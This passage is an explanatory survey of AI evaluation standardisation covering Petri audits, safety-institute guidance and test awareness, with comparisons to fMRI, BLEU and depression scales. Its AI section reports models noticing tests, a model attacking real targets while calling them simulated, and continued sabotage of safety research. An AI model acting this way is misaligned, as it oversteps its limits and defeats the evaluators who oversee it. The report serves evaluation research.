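In another of OpenAI's tests, the model acts as a maths tutor that must guide the student without giving the answer, and the user tries to talk it into giving the answer. OpenAI's models accept a developer message as well as a system message. With the developer message included, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Claude has no equivalent of the developer message, so OpenAI based the comparison on system messages alone, where GPT-4.1 did less well.

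That choice gives every model the same kind of instruction, but it tests OpenAI's models without a protection that a careful developer would use. Including the message would show how well each product can be made to work, but the scores would no longer compare the models alone. Both scores are useful, and OpenAI reported them separately so readers can choose between them.

### Grader errors in the worst tenth

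For the jailbreak test, OpenAI used a version of StrongREJECT with a metric called Goodness@0.1. A grader gives each response a badness score from 0 to 1. Goodness@0.1 is the average of 1 minus the badness score over the 10% of attempts with the most harmful results.

One prompt came from a landlord who despised certain tenants and asked what he could say without breaking anti-discrimination law. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria, such as income and rental history, and told him to apply them equally to everyone. OpenAI's staff read many such cases and concluded that most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models came from grader errors. This conclusion is more credible because it favours a competitor.

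Looking only at the worst tenth magnifies this kind of error. Suppose two models never give a harmful answer to any of 1,200 prompts. The grader wrongly gives a badness of 1 to 2% of one model's responses and 5% of the other's, and gives all the rest 0:

| | Model with 2% false alarms | Model with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 1,200 responses | 24 | 60 |
| Average goodness, all responses | 0.98 | 0.95 |
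| Average goodness, worst 120 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A three-point difference in the grader's error rate becomes a 30-point difference in the score. Looking at the worst cases makes sense because an attacker needs only one prompt that works, but the metric is only as reliable as the grader is on those cases.

An average scheming rate can also obscure how the scheming is spread across tasks. A model that schemes in 65% of runs on one task and never on the other 12 has an average rate of 5%, and so does a model that schemes in 5% of runs on every task. The first has one serious weakness that its developer might fix, while the second is slightly unreliable on every task. OpenAI therefore also counted the tasks on which each model's rate was zero, below 5% and below 50%.

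On SimpleQA, the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models, although the Claude models refused far more often. If one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right, and another answers 90 and gets 45 right, the second has three times as many correct answers and errors. To rank them, an evaluator must decide how much worse an error is than a refusal, which depends on the user.

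OpenAI found the exchange straightforward to run, but said more standard evaluation software would make the next one easier. Anthropic released such a tool two months later.

### How Petri runs an audit

Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, is open-source software in which AI models test another model. Anthropic had already used it in its collaboration with OpenAI. An audit has four parts:

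1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a description in plain language of a situation to explore.
2. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario. It plays the user and invents the results of any tools.
3. The target, the model under test, responds over several turns.
4. A judge reads the transcript and scores it on a fixed list of dimensions, such as deception or sycophancy.

Suppose the seed is an instruction to test whether the target hides its own mistakes. The auditor might cast the target as a bookkeeping assistant and give it a ledger showing that the assistant paid an invoice twice. The auditor then plays the manager and asks for a summary of the day's work. If the target leaves out the double payment, the judge should give it a high score for deception.

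The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri's first tests, on 14 leading models, found deception and whistleblowing. Anthropic had earlier found that auditing agents could reliably flag misaligned behaviour. These results show that such agents can find problems, and a researcher can confirm each one by reading the transcript. The results are much weaker evidence about what an audit misses. A low score may mean that the target model behaves well or that the auditor never found the situation in which it misbehaves. To estimate the miss rate, someone would have to plant known faults in models and count how many the auditor finds.

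Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the simulations more realistic. Version 3.0 followed in May 2026, and Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, the non-profit that also helps develop Inspect. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI tried a pre-release version of Petri on Sonnet 4.5.

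### Changing the auditor or the judge

Petri's users can choose the auditor and the judge, and version 3.0 lets them adjust the auditor and the target independently. Two laboratories can therefore both report "Petri scores" that come from different models. In symbols, the score of target m on dimension d is

score_d(m) = average over seeds s of E[J_d(T)], where T ~ P(T | s, A, m)

Here T is a transcript, A is the auditor and J_d is the judge's score on dimension d. The judge is used only in the last step, so a laboratory can measure the effect of changing the judge by rescoring saved transcripts. Changing the auditor requires new conversations, because the auditor helps write the transcripts.

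A change of auditor can also affect targets differently. These invented figures are the shares of audits in which the judge finds deception:

| | Target X | Target Y |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 12% | 8% |
| Auditor 2 | 10% | 18% |

If one laboratory published X's score from auditor 1 and another published Y's score from auditor 2, Y would look six points worse. But Y is four points better than X when auditor 1 tests both, and eight points worse when auditor 2 does. The laboratories could discover this only by running both auditors on both targets. Auditor 2 may be better at finding Y's particular weakness, in which case its higher score for Y is more informative.

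Even a fixed auditor gives each target a different test, because it adapts to the target's replies. OpenAI's replayed attacks gave every model the same prompts, but human testers had shaped those prompts around one company's models. An adaptive auditor can search for each target's own weak points, which is fairer if the aim is to find out how badly each can behave. It is worse for measuring small differences between targets, because their scores also depend on chance and the auditor's skill.

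Two laboratories that share Petri's seeds and dimensions test for the same kinds of behaviour, but their scores are comparable only if they also use the same auditor and judge models, with the same versions and settings. A confirmed bad transcript is easier for another laboratory to use than a score, because the laboratory can read it without having to trust the auditor or the judge.

### What the institutes agree on

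Governments test models through their own institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with a joint pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. Members later ran joint tests in several languages and joint tests of agents. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the UK as coordinator.

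UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points of agreement among members. Evaluators should state their objective before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report each evaluation separately. They should check transcripts for faults and include estimates of uncertainty. They should also consider other languages and cultures, where safeguards may work differently. A refusal rate measured in English may not hold in Swahili, even with the same harness and judge.

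The five open questions are harder:

- Should evaluations rest on a risk model, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators with little money or time do first?
- Which details should they publish, and which would help someone do harm?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test whole AI systems and not just models?

The members agreed that evaluators should disclose their methods, but not on a common form for doing so. A strict template makes reports easier to compare, while a flexible one can accommodate tests that its designers never considered. Every Eval Ever takes the flexible approach by making most fields optional.

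UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a later meeting in Seoul and papers by three members. Singapore's institute wrote about testing systems, France's about priorities and Canada's about disclosure. The Canadian paper argues for as much openness as possible while withholding sensitive material, such as datasets on chemical or biological hazards and details of jailbreaks. The most dangerous capabilities will therefore be among the hardest for outsiders to check. A second institute with access to the private data could rerun the test and publish only whether the results agree.

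### What evaluators should fix and disclose

The Network's first detailed guidance is NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Besides the common scoring and flexible prompts already mentioned, it asks evaluators to keep full logs from both the tested model and the judge, and to record:

- the model version, the provider and the exact version of the evaluation code
- prompts, sampling settings and reasoning effort
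- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them
- which settings they tried and discarded, and why

An evaluator who tries 20 prompts and reports the best result will overstate the model's ability. NAAIMES recommends using 2 to 5 test items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and only the remaining 20–30% for the reported score.

Saving some questions for the final score protects against overfitting but makes that score less precise. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a model that gets 70% right has a standard error of 4.6 points. If the evaluator saves 25 questions for the final score, the standard error doubles to 9.2 points. Two institutes that follow the advice but save different questions could easily get scores ten points apart. NAAIMES notes that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tuning items is what usually matters.

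Even with identical settings, testers may not be testing identical models. Companies that serve the same open weights may use different numerical precision or context lengths, and outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero because of how a provider groups requests. NAAIMES advises comparing early results with published scores and investigating large discrepancies.

The guidance's main limitation for alignment evaluation is that it leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. OpenAI described its tests of Claude as an exploration of propensities, and Petri audits have the same purpose. The most detailed international text therefore covers capability tests far better than behavioral tests. NAAIMES says that many of the guidance's practices also apply to agents, and its members plan to focus on agents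 next.

The Network built on AI 800-2, a draft that NIST put out for comment in January 2026. The draft covers objectives, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on the reliability of agents. In a related document, AI 800-3, NIST recommends a family of statistical models for estimating uncertainty and demonstrates them on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

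None of these texts binds anyone in law:

| Text | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Voluntary | Good practice from choosing a benchmark to reporting results |
| NAAIMES guidance | Voluntary | Common scoring, with settings and logs on record |
| UK Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard | A condition for submitting an evaluation | Logs of quality checks, and tests of custom scorers |
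| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility |

The UK government's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* is narrow but easy to enforce. Contributors must show, with an Inspect log, that a person or a frontier model can complete at least one sample. This would catch a task that a broken tool makes impossible, but not a test that accepts wrong answers.

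The EU's code has the most legal weight of the four because companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. It doesn't specify a harness or a judge, so developers could comply using Inspect, Petri or their own software, and their scores might not be comparable.

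### Models that suspect a test

Testers who follow the same procedure assume that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. In the 2025 exchange, o3 concluded that one impossible coding task was "likely a honeypot", a situation set up to tempt it. Opus 4 wrote that another task might be a test of decision-making under pressure.

Newer models consider much more often that they might be in an evaluation. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's figure comes from an audit in which an investigator with interpretability tools reads the model's internal states and a judge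 scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A transcript counts if it scores at least 6, which means that the awareness influenced something the model did. UK AISI's count doesn't require that influence, so the two figures don't conflict, even though both might appear under "evaluation awareness".

As cheema points out, neither the size nor the direction of the effect is clear from Anthropic's figure. The direction matters a great deal. Suppose two models behave identically in ordinary use, but model A suspects a test in 40% of evaluation runs and model B in 90%. If b_t is the rate of misbehaviour when a model suspects a test, b_o is the rate when it doesn't, and q is the share of runs in which it is suspicious, the evaluator will observe

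q × b_t + (1 − q) × b_o

| How suspicion affects both models | Ordinary rate | Observed, model A | Observed, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour falls from 10% to 1% | 10% | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Misbehaviour rises from 1% to 10% | 1% | 4.6% | 9.1% |

Model B looks much safer than A in the first row and much more dangerous in the second. Both differences are false, and even a perfectly standardised test would reproduce them.

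The second row is included because a model that believes nobody is real may also believe that nothing it does can cause harm. In a 2026 UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the testers had left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

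The second finding is more worrying because it suggests that the model's talk of simulation was sometimes an excuse rather than a mistake. An evaluator who excluded runs in which the model mentioned a simulation would have missed this warning sign. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even in those runs.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had recognised the test. The same doubt applies to UK AISI's tests of whether models continue sabotage of safety research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases and Opus 4.7 in none, but UK AISI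 advised caution, partly because models increasingly notice when they are being evaluated.

Reading a model's reasoning for signs of suspicion helps less than it used to. In its December report, UK AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. NAAIMES tells evaluators to report any suspicion a model expresses, but warns that a model may be suspicious without saying so.

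Evaluators can measure the effect more directly by running the same scenario with and without cues that give the test away, then comparing the model's behavior. They can also make the test more like ordinary use. Anthropic says Petri's add-on for this, Dish, can run the target with the real system prompt and scaffold from its deployment. But each company uses a different prompt and scaffold, so making audits more realistic also makes the test conditions less alike across companies' models.

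## Standards in brain imaging, machine translation and mental health

Researchers in several other fields agreed on common formats, software or questionnaires years before AI evaluators did, and some have since measured how much this helped. Brain-imaging teams now share data in a standard format but still draw different conclusions from the same scans. Machine translation researchers have a program that holds constant an arbitrary setting that used to affect published scores. In mental health, major funders have chosen standard questionnaires, but critics think they chose too early.

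### BIDS and fMRIPrep

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in brain activity. Every second or two, the scanner records a value for each of many thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels. Researchers estimate how closely each voxel's signal follows the events of a task and use these estimates to make a statistical map of the brain. They then identify the regions that respond by keeping only the voxels whose values exceed a threshold.

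Gorgolewski, Auer and colleagues (2016), in *The brain imaging data structure, a format for organizing and describing outputs*, introduced the format that many laboratories now use, BIDS. According to *Motion-BIDS*, which extends it to recordings of body movement, BIDS specifies which data to include, how to arrange them in folders, how to name the files, and how to write the accompanying metadata. A gambling experiment might have these files for its first participant:

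| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `sub-01_task-gamble_bold.nii.gz` | The scans |
| `sub-01_task-gamble_bold.json` | Technical settings, such as the time between scans |
| `sub-01_task-gamble_events.tsv` | When each event started and how long it lasted |

BIDS uses ordinary file types, so it needs no database or special software. A validator that runs in a web browser checks whether a dataset follows the rules, but it can't check whether a researcher has labelled the events correctly. The labels may also be too sparse for someone with a new question. *HED LANG*, a vocabulary for describing language experiments, gives the example of a researcher looking for datasets that contain both nouns and verbs. BIDS alone doesn't guarantee that the files will include that information.

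Because the technical settings are always in the same place, software such as fMRIPrep can find them automatically and use them to prepare scans for analysis. fMRIPrep estimates and corrects head movement, adjusts for slight differences in when the scanner records each slice of the brain, and aligns each brain to a standard template. Most of the tools it runs come from older packages. It also writes a description of what it did, with version numbers, for researchers to paste into their papers. *The shared and unique neural correlates of personal semantic, general semantic, and episodic memory* reproduces that text word for word.

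fMRIPrep stops before the statistical analysis, and analysts differ in what they do next. In a study of anxiety and memory for faces, *Independent replications reveal anterior and posterior cingulate cortex activation underlying state anxiety-attenuated* face encoding, the researchers blurred the images with a 6 mm filter after running fMRIPrep. For *An fMRI dataset for whole-body somatotopic mapping in humans*, which maps body parts to places in the brain, the researchers added no filter. Blurring reduces noise and evens out differences in anatomy, but it also merges neighbouring areas, so both choices are reasonable. Both studies can truthfully report that they used fMRIPrep.

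| Choice | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|
| Where the scans and their settings are stored | BIDS |
| How to correct head movement and align brains | fMRIPrep, with some options for the user |
| How much to blur the images | The analyst |
| Which events and movement measures to put in the model | The analyst |
| What counts as significant activity | The analyst |

A pipeline also depends on assumptions about whose brain is scanned. In the first months of life, the contrast between grey and white matter on standard scans is the reverse of an adult's, so tools built for adults can fail. *fMRIPrep Lifespan* (Goncalves, Moser and colleagues, 2025) extended the fMRIPrep pipeline to developmental research.

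### Seventy teams and one dataset

The best evidence on what analysts do with shared data comes from *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, which Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published in 2020. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people who had accepted or rejected a series of gambles. Teams could start from the raw data or a version already processed with fMRIPrep. They tested nine hypotheses, such as whether activity in a region at the front of the brain falls as the possible loss grows. Each team used its usual methods, and no two chose the same workflow.

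The last column below follows from the published percentages. It gives the chance that two teams picked at random reached the same answer.

| Hypotheses | Teams reporting a significant effect | Chance that two teams agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.3% | 73% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 | 21.4% to 37.1% | 53% to 66% |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 5.7% | 89% |

On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority. For the most disputed hypothesis, a reader could infer little from one team's paper about what another team would find in the same scans.

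The statistical maps were much more alike than the answers. For each hypothesis, a large group of teams had strongly correlated maps before they applied a threshold, even though some of them went on to answer yes and others no. An invented example with five voxels shows how this can happen:

| Voxel | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
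| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The correlation between the two columns is above 0.99. With a threshold of 3.1, team A reports activity in the region and team B doesn't. If both teams published the full map, readers would see that their results were nearly the same.

High correlations are somewhat flattering, though, because two maps can correlate perfectly even if one is only half as strong as the other.

Seven teams also had maps that ran opposite to the main group's on two hypotheses. At least four of those teams had made an error in their model, which failed to separate the effect of a larger gain from brain activity during the task in general. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, argue more broadly that avoidable pitfalls account for part of the disagreement in studies of this kind. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* combines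 maps from 55 of the 70 teams and assumes that every pipeline is correct. That assumption is convenient for measuring the effect of analysts' choices, but someone has to remove the faulty models first.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also found that teams with smoother maps were more likely to report an effect, and that the choice of software package mattered. Starting from the fMRIPrep version of the scans made no significant difference. fMRIPrep may still be useful, since it is designed to process scans consistently, and 70 teams are too few to detect a modest effect. But standardising the early steps left most of the disagreement in place.

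### The same analysis in three packages

Some of the 70 teams disagreed because they wanted different analyses. Bowring, Maumet and Nichols asked what happens when researchers try to run the same analysis in different software. The three dominant packages in fMRI research are AFNI, FSL and SPM. Pauli, Bowring and colleagues (2016) note in *Exploring fMRI Results Space* that all three do broadly the same analysis, but differ in how they describe basic concepts and in many details of preparation and modelling.

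In *Exploring the impact of analysis software on task fMRI results* (2019), Bowring and colleagues took three published studies with public data and reproduced the main result of each in all three software packages. The maps were broadly similar before thresholding, but the regions that passed the threshold could differ markedly. While working on a follow-up, they learned of a problem in the original article and published an erratum (2020). Public data and code make such corrections easier for both the original team and critics.

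The follow-up by Bowring, Nichols and Maumet (2021), *Isolating the sources of pipeline‐variability in group‐level task‐fMRI results*, used common processing for part of the analysis and switched software packages for the rest. A handful of steps caused most of the variation, but these steps differed between studies. The main source was the model of the brain's response in one study, the model of the noise in another, and the way of combining participants in the third. Standardising the step that mattered most in one dataset might therefore do little to reduce variation in another.

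Switching software packages doesn't always change a study's conclusions. *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* is an example from electroencephalography, which records electrical activity at the scalp, though one success with a different technique doesn't invalidate the fMRI results.

Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) write in *HCP Multi-Pipeline* that the root causes of this variation are still an open question. To help answer it, they ran 24 typical pipelines on scans of 1,080 people and released the maps. The pipelines cover every combination of two packages, two amounts of blurring, three ways of handling head movement and two models of the blood response. Researchers can therefore compare pipelines that differ in only one choice, which they can't do with the 70 teams because each team changed many things at once. In interpretability, Miller and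 colleagues similarly varied the ablation method for published circuits.

Differences between pipelines cause particular trouble when researchers pool data that other groups have already processed. *On the validity of fMRI mega-analyses using data processed with different pipelines* examines this practice. If most of the patients' scans were processed with SPM and most of the healthy volunteers' with FSL, a difference between the packages could be mistaken for an effect of the illness. If the raw scans are available in BIDS, researchers can reprocess them all in the same way. This is probably the format's greatest benefit to reproducibility, and it doesn't require analysts to agree on anything else.

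### How tokenisation changes a BLEU score

Machine translation researchers had a simpler problem. Since 2002, their dominant measure has been BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy), which compares a system's translation with one or more human reference translations by counting shared words and phrases. As *TensorBLEU* (2025) gives it, the formula is

BLEU = BP × exp(Σₙ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of the system's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. Usually n runs from 1 to 4 and the weights wₙ are equal. Each sequence counts at most as often as it appears in the reference, so a system can't raise its score by repeating "the". The brevity penalty, BP, lowers the score if the translation is shorter than the reference.

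Before counting words, the program has to decide what a word is. This step is tokenisation, and it applies to the reference as well as the translation. Suppose the reference is "It uses a rich-text editor." and the system writes "It uses a rich text editor." To keep the arithmetic short, this example counts only single tokens and pairs:

| | "rich-text" kept whole | "rich-text" split into three tokens |
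|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the reference | 6 | 8 |
| Single tokens that match | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Pairs that match | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.87 |
| Score | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The translation is the same in both columns. Splitting the hyphenated word creates more matches but also lengthens the reference, which triggers the penalty, so the net effect of a tokenisation rule is hard to predict.

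Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured the effect on real output. He took one online system's translations from WMT 2017, the field's annual evaluation conference, and scored them with several common configurations. Three language directions show the pattern:

| Tokenisation | German to English | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A widely used external tokeniser | 31.2 | 25.8 | 33.3 |
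| The same, with compounds split | 31.7 | 26.1 | 33.3 |
| The rules inside WMT's official script | 33.0 | 26.6 | 32.0 |

The official rules raise the German-to-English score by 1.8 points and lower the English-to-Russian score by 1.3, so no fixed correction would work, as with the MMLU scoring rules. Post points out that these differences are larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

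Ignoring capital letters also raised the official German-to-English score from 33.0 to 34.2, and adding a second reference translation raised one English-to-Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25. The test set could be ambiguous too, because the 2014 English–German data exist in versions with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences. Post tried to work out which configuration seven well-known papers had used and couldn't tell for four, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models.

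### sacreBLEU's settings signature

Post's remedy was a small program called sacreBLEU. It downloads the standard test sets, takes untokenised text from the system, and applies WMT's tokenisation to both that text and the reference. Users never handle the reference, so they can't alter it by accident. Post had seen this happen in his own work, where an early script processed the reference and changed scores by half a point.

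sacreBLEU also prints a line of abbreviated settings to copy into the paper. In Post's example, `c.mixed` means that the score distinguishes capitals, and `tok.13a` means that the program used tokenisation rule 13a. The rest of the line gives the language direction (English to German), the number of references (one), the method for handling zero counts (exponential smoothing), the test set (2014) and the version of sacreBLEU (1.2.10). A schema such as Every Eval Ever's records the same kind of information about a language-model test, but sacreBLEU fills in the whole line automatically.

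Post cites a precedent from research on parsing, in which programs work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Parsing scores also depend on small decisions, such as whether to count punctuation. Parsing researchers had adopted one program, `evalb`, with a file that settled each decision, and Post credits it with almost thirty years of comparable scores.

Publishing a better tool didn't ensure that people used it properly. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) examined 769 papers and found that authors had increasingly copied scores from earlier papers for comparison, which was rare before 2015. Even in 2020, some authors who copied scores weren't using sacreBLEU, and users of sacreBLEU often left out the signature. In a test on recent systems, normalising punctuation and using aggressive tokenisation raised BLEU by several points without changing the translations.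 SacreBLEU ensures comparable scores only when the signatures match and authors print them, although *TensorBLEU*, which presents a program for computing BLEU during training, calls it the "gold standard" for published results and says it ensures comparable scores.

Many translation researchers have since moved to COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings. The old problem returned, because the score now depends on which version of the network someone runs and at what numerical precision. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar et al., 2024) responded with sacreCOMET, a package that prints a signature for COMET scores.

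### Faulty ROUGE software, and scores that miss the meaning

Researchers who study automatic summaries use a related metric, ROUGE, which measures how much of a human-written summary's wording appears in the machine's. Its scores also depend on arbitrary settings, such as whether the program first reduces words to their stems. If the human wrote "The banks raised interest rates" and the machine wrote "Bank raises rates", one of the five reference words matches exactly, so the score for single words is 20%. With stemming, three match and the score is 60%.

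In *Rogue Scores* (2023), Grusky reviewed more than 2,000 publications that used ROUGE. Most omitted settings needed to reproduce their scores, as translation papers had done with BLEU. Grusky also found that thousands of papers had relied on unofficial ROUGE packages whose defects produced provably wrong scores. Because few authors cite the software they used, it is nearly impossible to tell which published scores are affected.

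Changing the tokenisation rule gives a legitimate BLEU score on a different scale, and a signature is enough to identify the rule. If a ROUGE package is defective, however, its scores aren't ROUGE scores, and discovering the defect takes a comparison with the reference implementation. A signature with the package name and version would then help readers find the affected papers.

Even correctly computed overlap can be a poor guide to quality. Suppose the reference is "The patient should take 5 mg twice daily." and two systems produce these translations:

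| Translation | BLEU, sequences of up to four tokens |
|---|---|
| The patient should take 50 mg twice daily. | 0.60 |
| Give 5 mg two times a day. | 0 |

The first translation gives ten times the correct dose but scores higher because most of its wording matches the reference. The second is correct but shares no three-word sequence with it. Every copy of sacreBLEU with the same settings would rank them the same way.

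The example is harsher than BLEU's normal use, which is to score whole test sets. Over thousands of sentences, a system that translates well tends to share more phrases with the references. Post describes BLEU's correlation with human judgements as reasonable and credits it with guiding a decade and a half of progress, but acknowledges that its weaknesses "abound". In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Ehud Reiter concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU to diagnose problems while developing translation systems, but not to judge single texts, test scientific hypotheses or evaluate anything other than translation.

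Reiter (2022) was more sceptical about ROUGE. In *why is rouge so popular*, he wrote that he knew of no solid evidence that it predicts how useful a summary is in practice. It had been a poor predictor in a student project he described, and the little earlier work he knew of hadn't found good correlations either. This is one expert's view of the evidence, and it doesn't prove that ROUGE never works. Still, someone who chooses a summariser for doctors by its ROUGE score has little reason to expect doctors to find its summaries the most useful.

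### Common questionnaires for depression and anxiety

Translation researchers can rescore saved output if they later choose a different tokenisation. Mental health researchers are more limited by their original choice of questions, because they can't recover answers to questions they didn't ask. They also lack a reference to check against, since no blood test or scan reliably measures most common mental health conditions.

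Mental health researchers rely on a great many questionnaires. *The challenge of ensuring affordability, sustainability, consistency, and adaptability in the common metrics agenda* (Krause, Chung and colleagues, 2021) counts more than 280 depression scales from the past century. A review of 30 treatment trials for adolescent depression found 19 different instruments for measuring symptom severity.

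In July 2020, two of the largest funders of mental health research, the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) and the British foundation Wellcome, announced a common set:

| Questionnaire | What it covers |
|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Depression in adults |
| GAD-7 | Anxiety in adults |
| RCADS | Depression and anxiety in children and adolescents |
| WHODAS | Effects on adults' daily functioning |

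NIMH (2020) announced that it expected applicants to collect these measures, along with basic demographic data and a broad symptom checklist, though applicants could instead explain why they didn't plan to. It exempted training awards, small grants and some other programmes. Wellcome's *Common metrics in mental health research* requires researchers who collect data on anxiety or depression to use at least one of the four measures, and allows shorter versions or none only in exceptional cases.

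*Common metrics for mental health* (Dalzell, 2020) quotes Miranda Wolpert, Wellcome's director of mental health, arguing that without common measures scientists can't know whether they are "investigating the same or different things".

### Two depression scales with different symptoms

The problem Wolpert describes is real, because "depression" covers a wide range of experiences and each scale samples some of them. The PHQ-9 asks how often nine symptoms have bothered a person in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, for a total of up to 27. Its nine symptoms closely follow the definition of major depression in the *DSM*, the American diagnostic manual. The CES-D, an older scale with 20 questions and a maximum of 60, was made for surveys of the general population. Both give a "depression score", but they differ in what they ask:

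| Symptom | PHQ-9 | CES-D |
|---|---|---|
| Low mood | Yes | Yes |
| Poor sleep | Yes | Yes |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | Yes | No |
| Crying | No | Yes |
| Loneliness | No | Yes |

A drug that cures severe insomnia and changes nothing else could lower a patient's PHQ-9 score by up to 3 points out of 27 (11% of the scale) and their CES-D score by up to 3 out of 60 (5%). Two trials of that drug could disagree only because they used different questionnaires.

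Fried compared seven common depression scales in 2017 and counted 52 different symptoms. Only 12% appeared in all seven scales, and 40% appeared in just one. Scales for other conditions also differ in the symptoms they cover. Krause and colleagues cite a review of 126 questionnaires in which the similarity of symptoms between scales for the same condition ranged from 29% for bipolar disorder to 58% for obsessive-compulsive disorder.

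Using one scale for everyone removes this source of disagreement, but patients with very different symptoms can still get the same total. On the PHQ-9, one patient might score 3 each for poor sleep, tiredness and appetite, and another 3 each for low mood, worthlessness and thoughts of death, giving both a total of 9. Wellcome requires researchers to record and report the answer to each question, which would let a later reader tell the two patients apart.

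### Patalay and Fried's objections

Patalay and Fried (*Prescribing measures*, 2020) agreed that standardisation has obvious benefits, but objected to requiring these scales. They doubted that a questionnaire made for one setting would work in others. The PHQ-9, for example, is a short screening tool, and its makers didn't design it to track the severity of depression during treatment. Researchers had also seldom used the four scales in some of the settings the funders cared about. Of 81 studies of school programmes against depression and anxiety, none had used the RCADS and only one the PHQ-9 and GAD-7.

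Using a scale to compare groups requires measurement invariance. People with the same severity should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

P(answer | severity, group) = P(answer | severity)

Suppose two people are equally depressed, but the second also has a chronic illness that adds two points for tiredness and one for poor appetite to their PHQ-9 score. The first might score 8 and the second 11. Many clinicians investigate further at a score of 10, so they would follow up only the second person. Patalay and Fried cite research suggesting that PHQ-9 scores may not be comparable in some clinical samples. If so, two studies can use the same questionnaire and still measure different things, which is the confusion Wolpert wanted to end.

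They also feared that the choice would narrow research to the symptoms on the PHQ-9. Anger and anxiety are common in people with depression and are associated with worse outcomes, but the scale covers neither. They argued that funders would entrench the *DSM*'s definition of depression by requiring a scale so close to it, just as researchers were moving away from that definition.

Their most interesting objection is that a finding is better supported when it holds across several imperfect scales than when every trial uses the same one. A common scale would prevent trials from disagreeing about a treatment only because their scales differ. But when two trials using the same scale agree, nobody can tell whether the treatment works or merely improves the symptoms on that scale, perhaps while making others worse.

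Finally, Patalay and Fried worried that other funders, journals and health services would treat the chosen scales as a gold standard. Good existing datasets that lack them might lose value, and a study that had followed people for decades might switch questionnaires and make its new data hard to compare with its old data. They recommended a longer list of approved scales, research into how well each scale works in different settings before anyone requires it, and clear warnings about the limits of the four chosen scales.

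### The supporters' case

Wellcome asks for the common scales as a minimum, lets researchers add others, and doesn't require the common ones to be a study's main outcome. Farber, Gage and colleagues (2023), in *Common measures in mental health*, explain the reasoning for a larger group of funders and journals. They accept that the measures may not capture the full range of experiences of a condition. The purpose is to link studies that otherwise have no measure in common.

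If one study uses the PHQ-9 and scale X, and another uses the PHQ-9 and scale Y, researchers can compare X with Y by estimating how each relates to the PHQ-9. Similarly, models that take two benchmarks can link the difficulty of the two benchmarks' questions. The PHQ-9 has to work the same way in both groups, though it doesn't have to be the best scale, so the objection about invariance applies fully.

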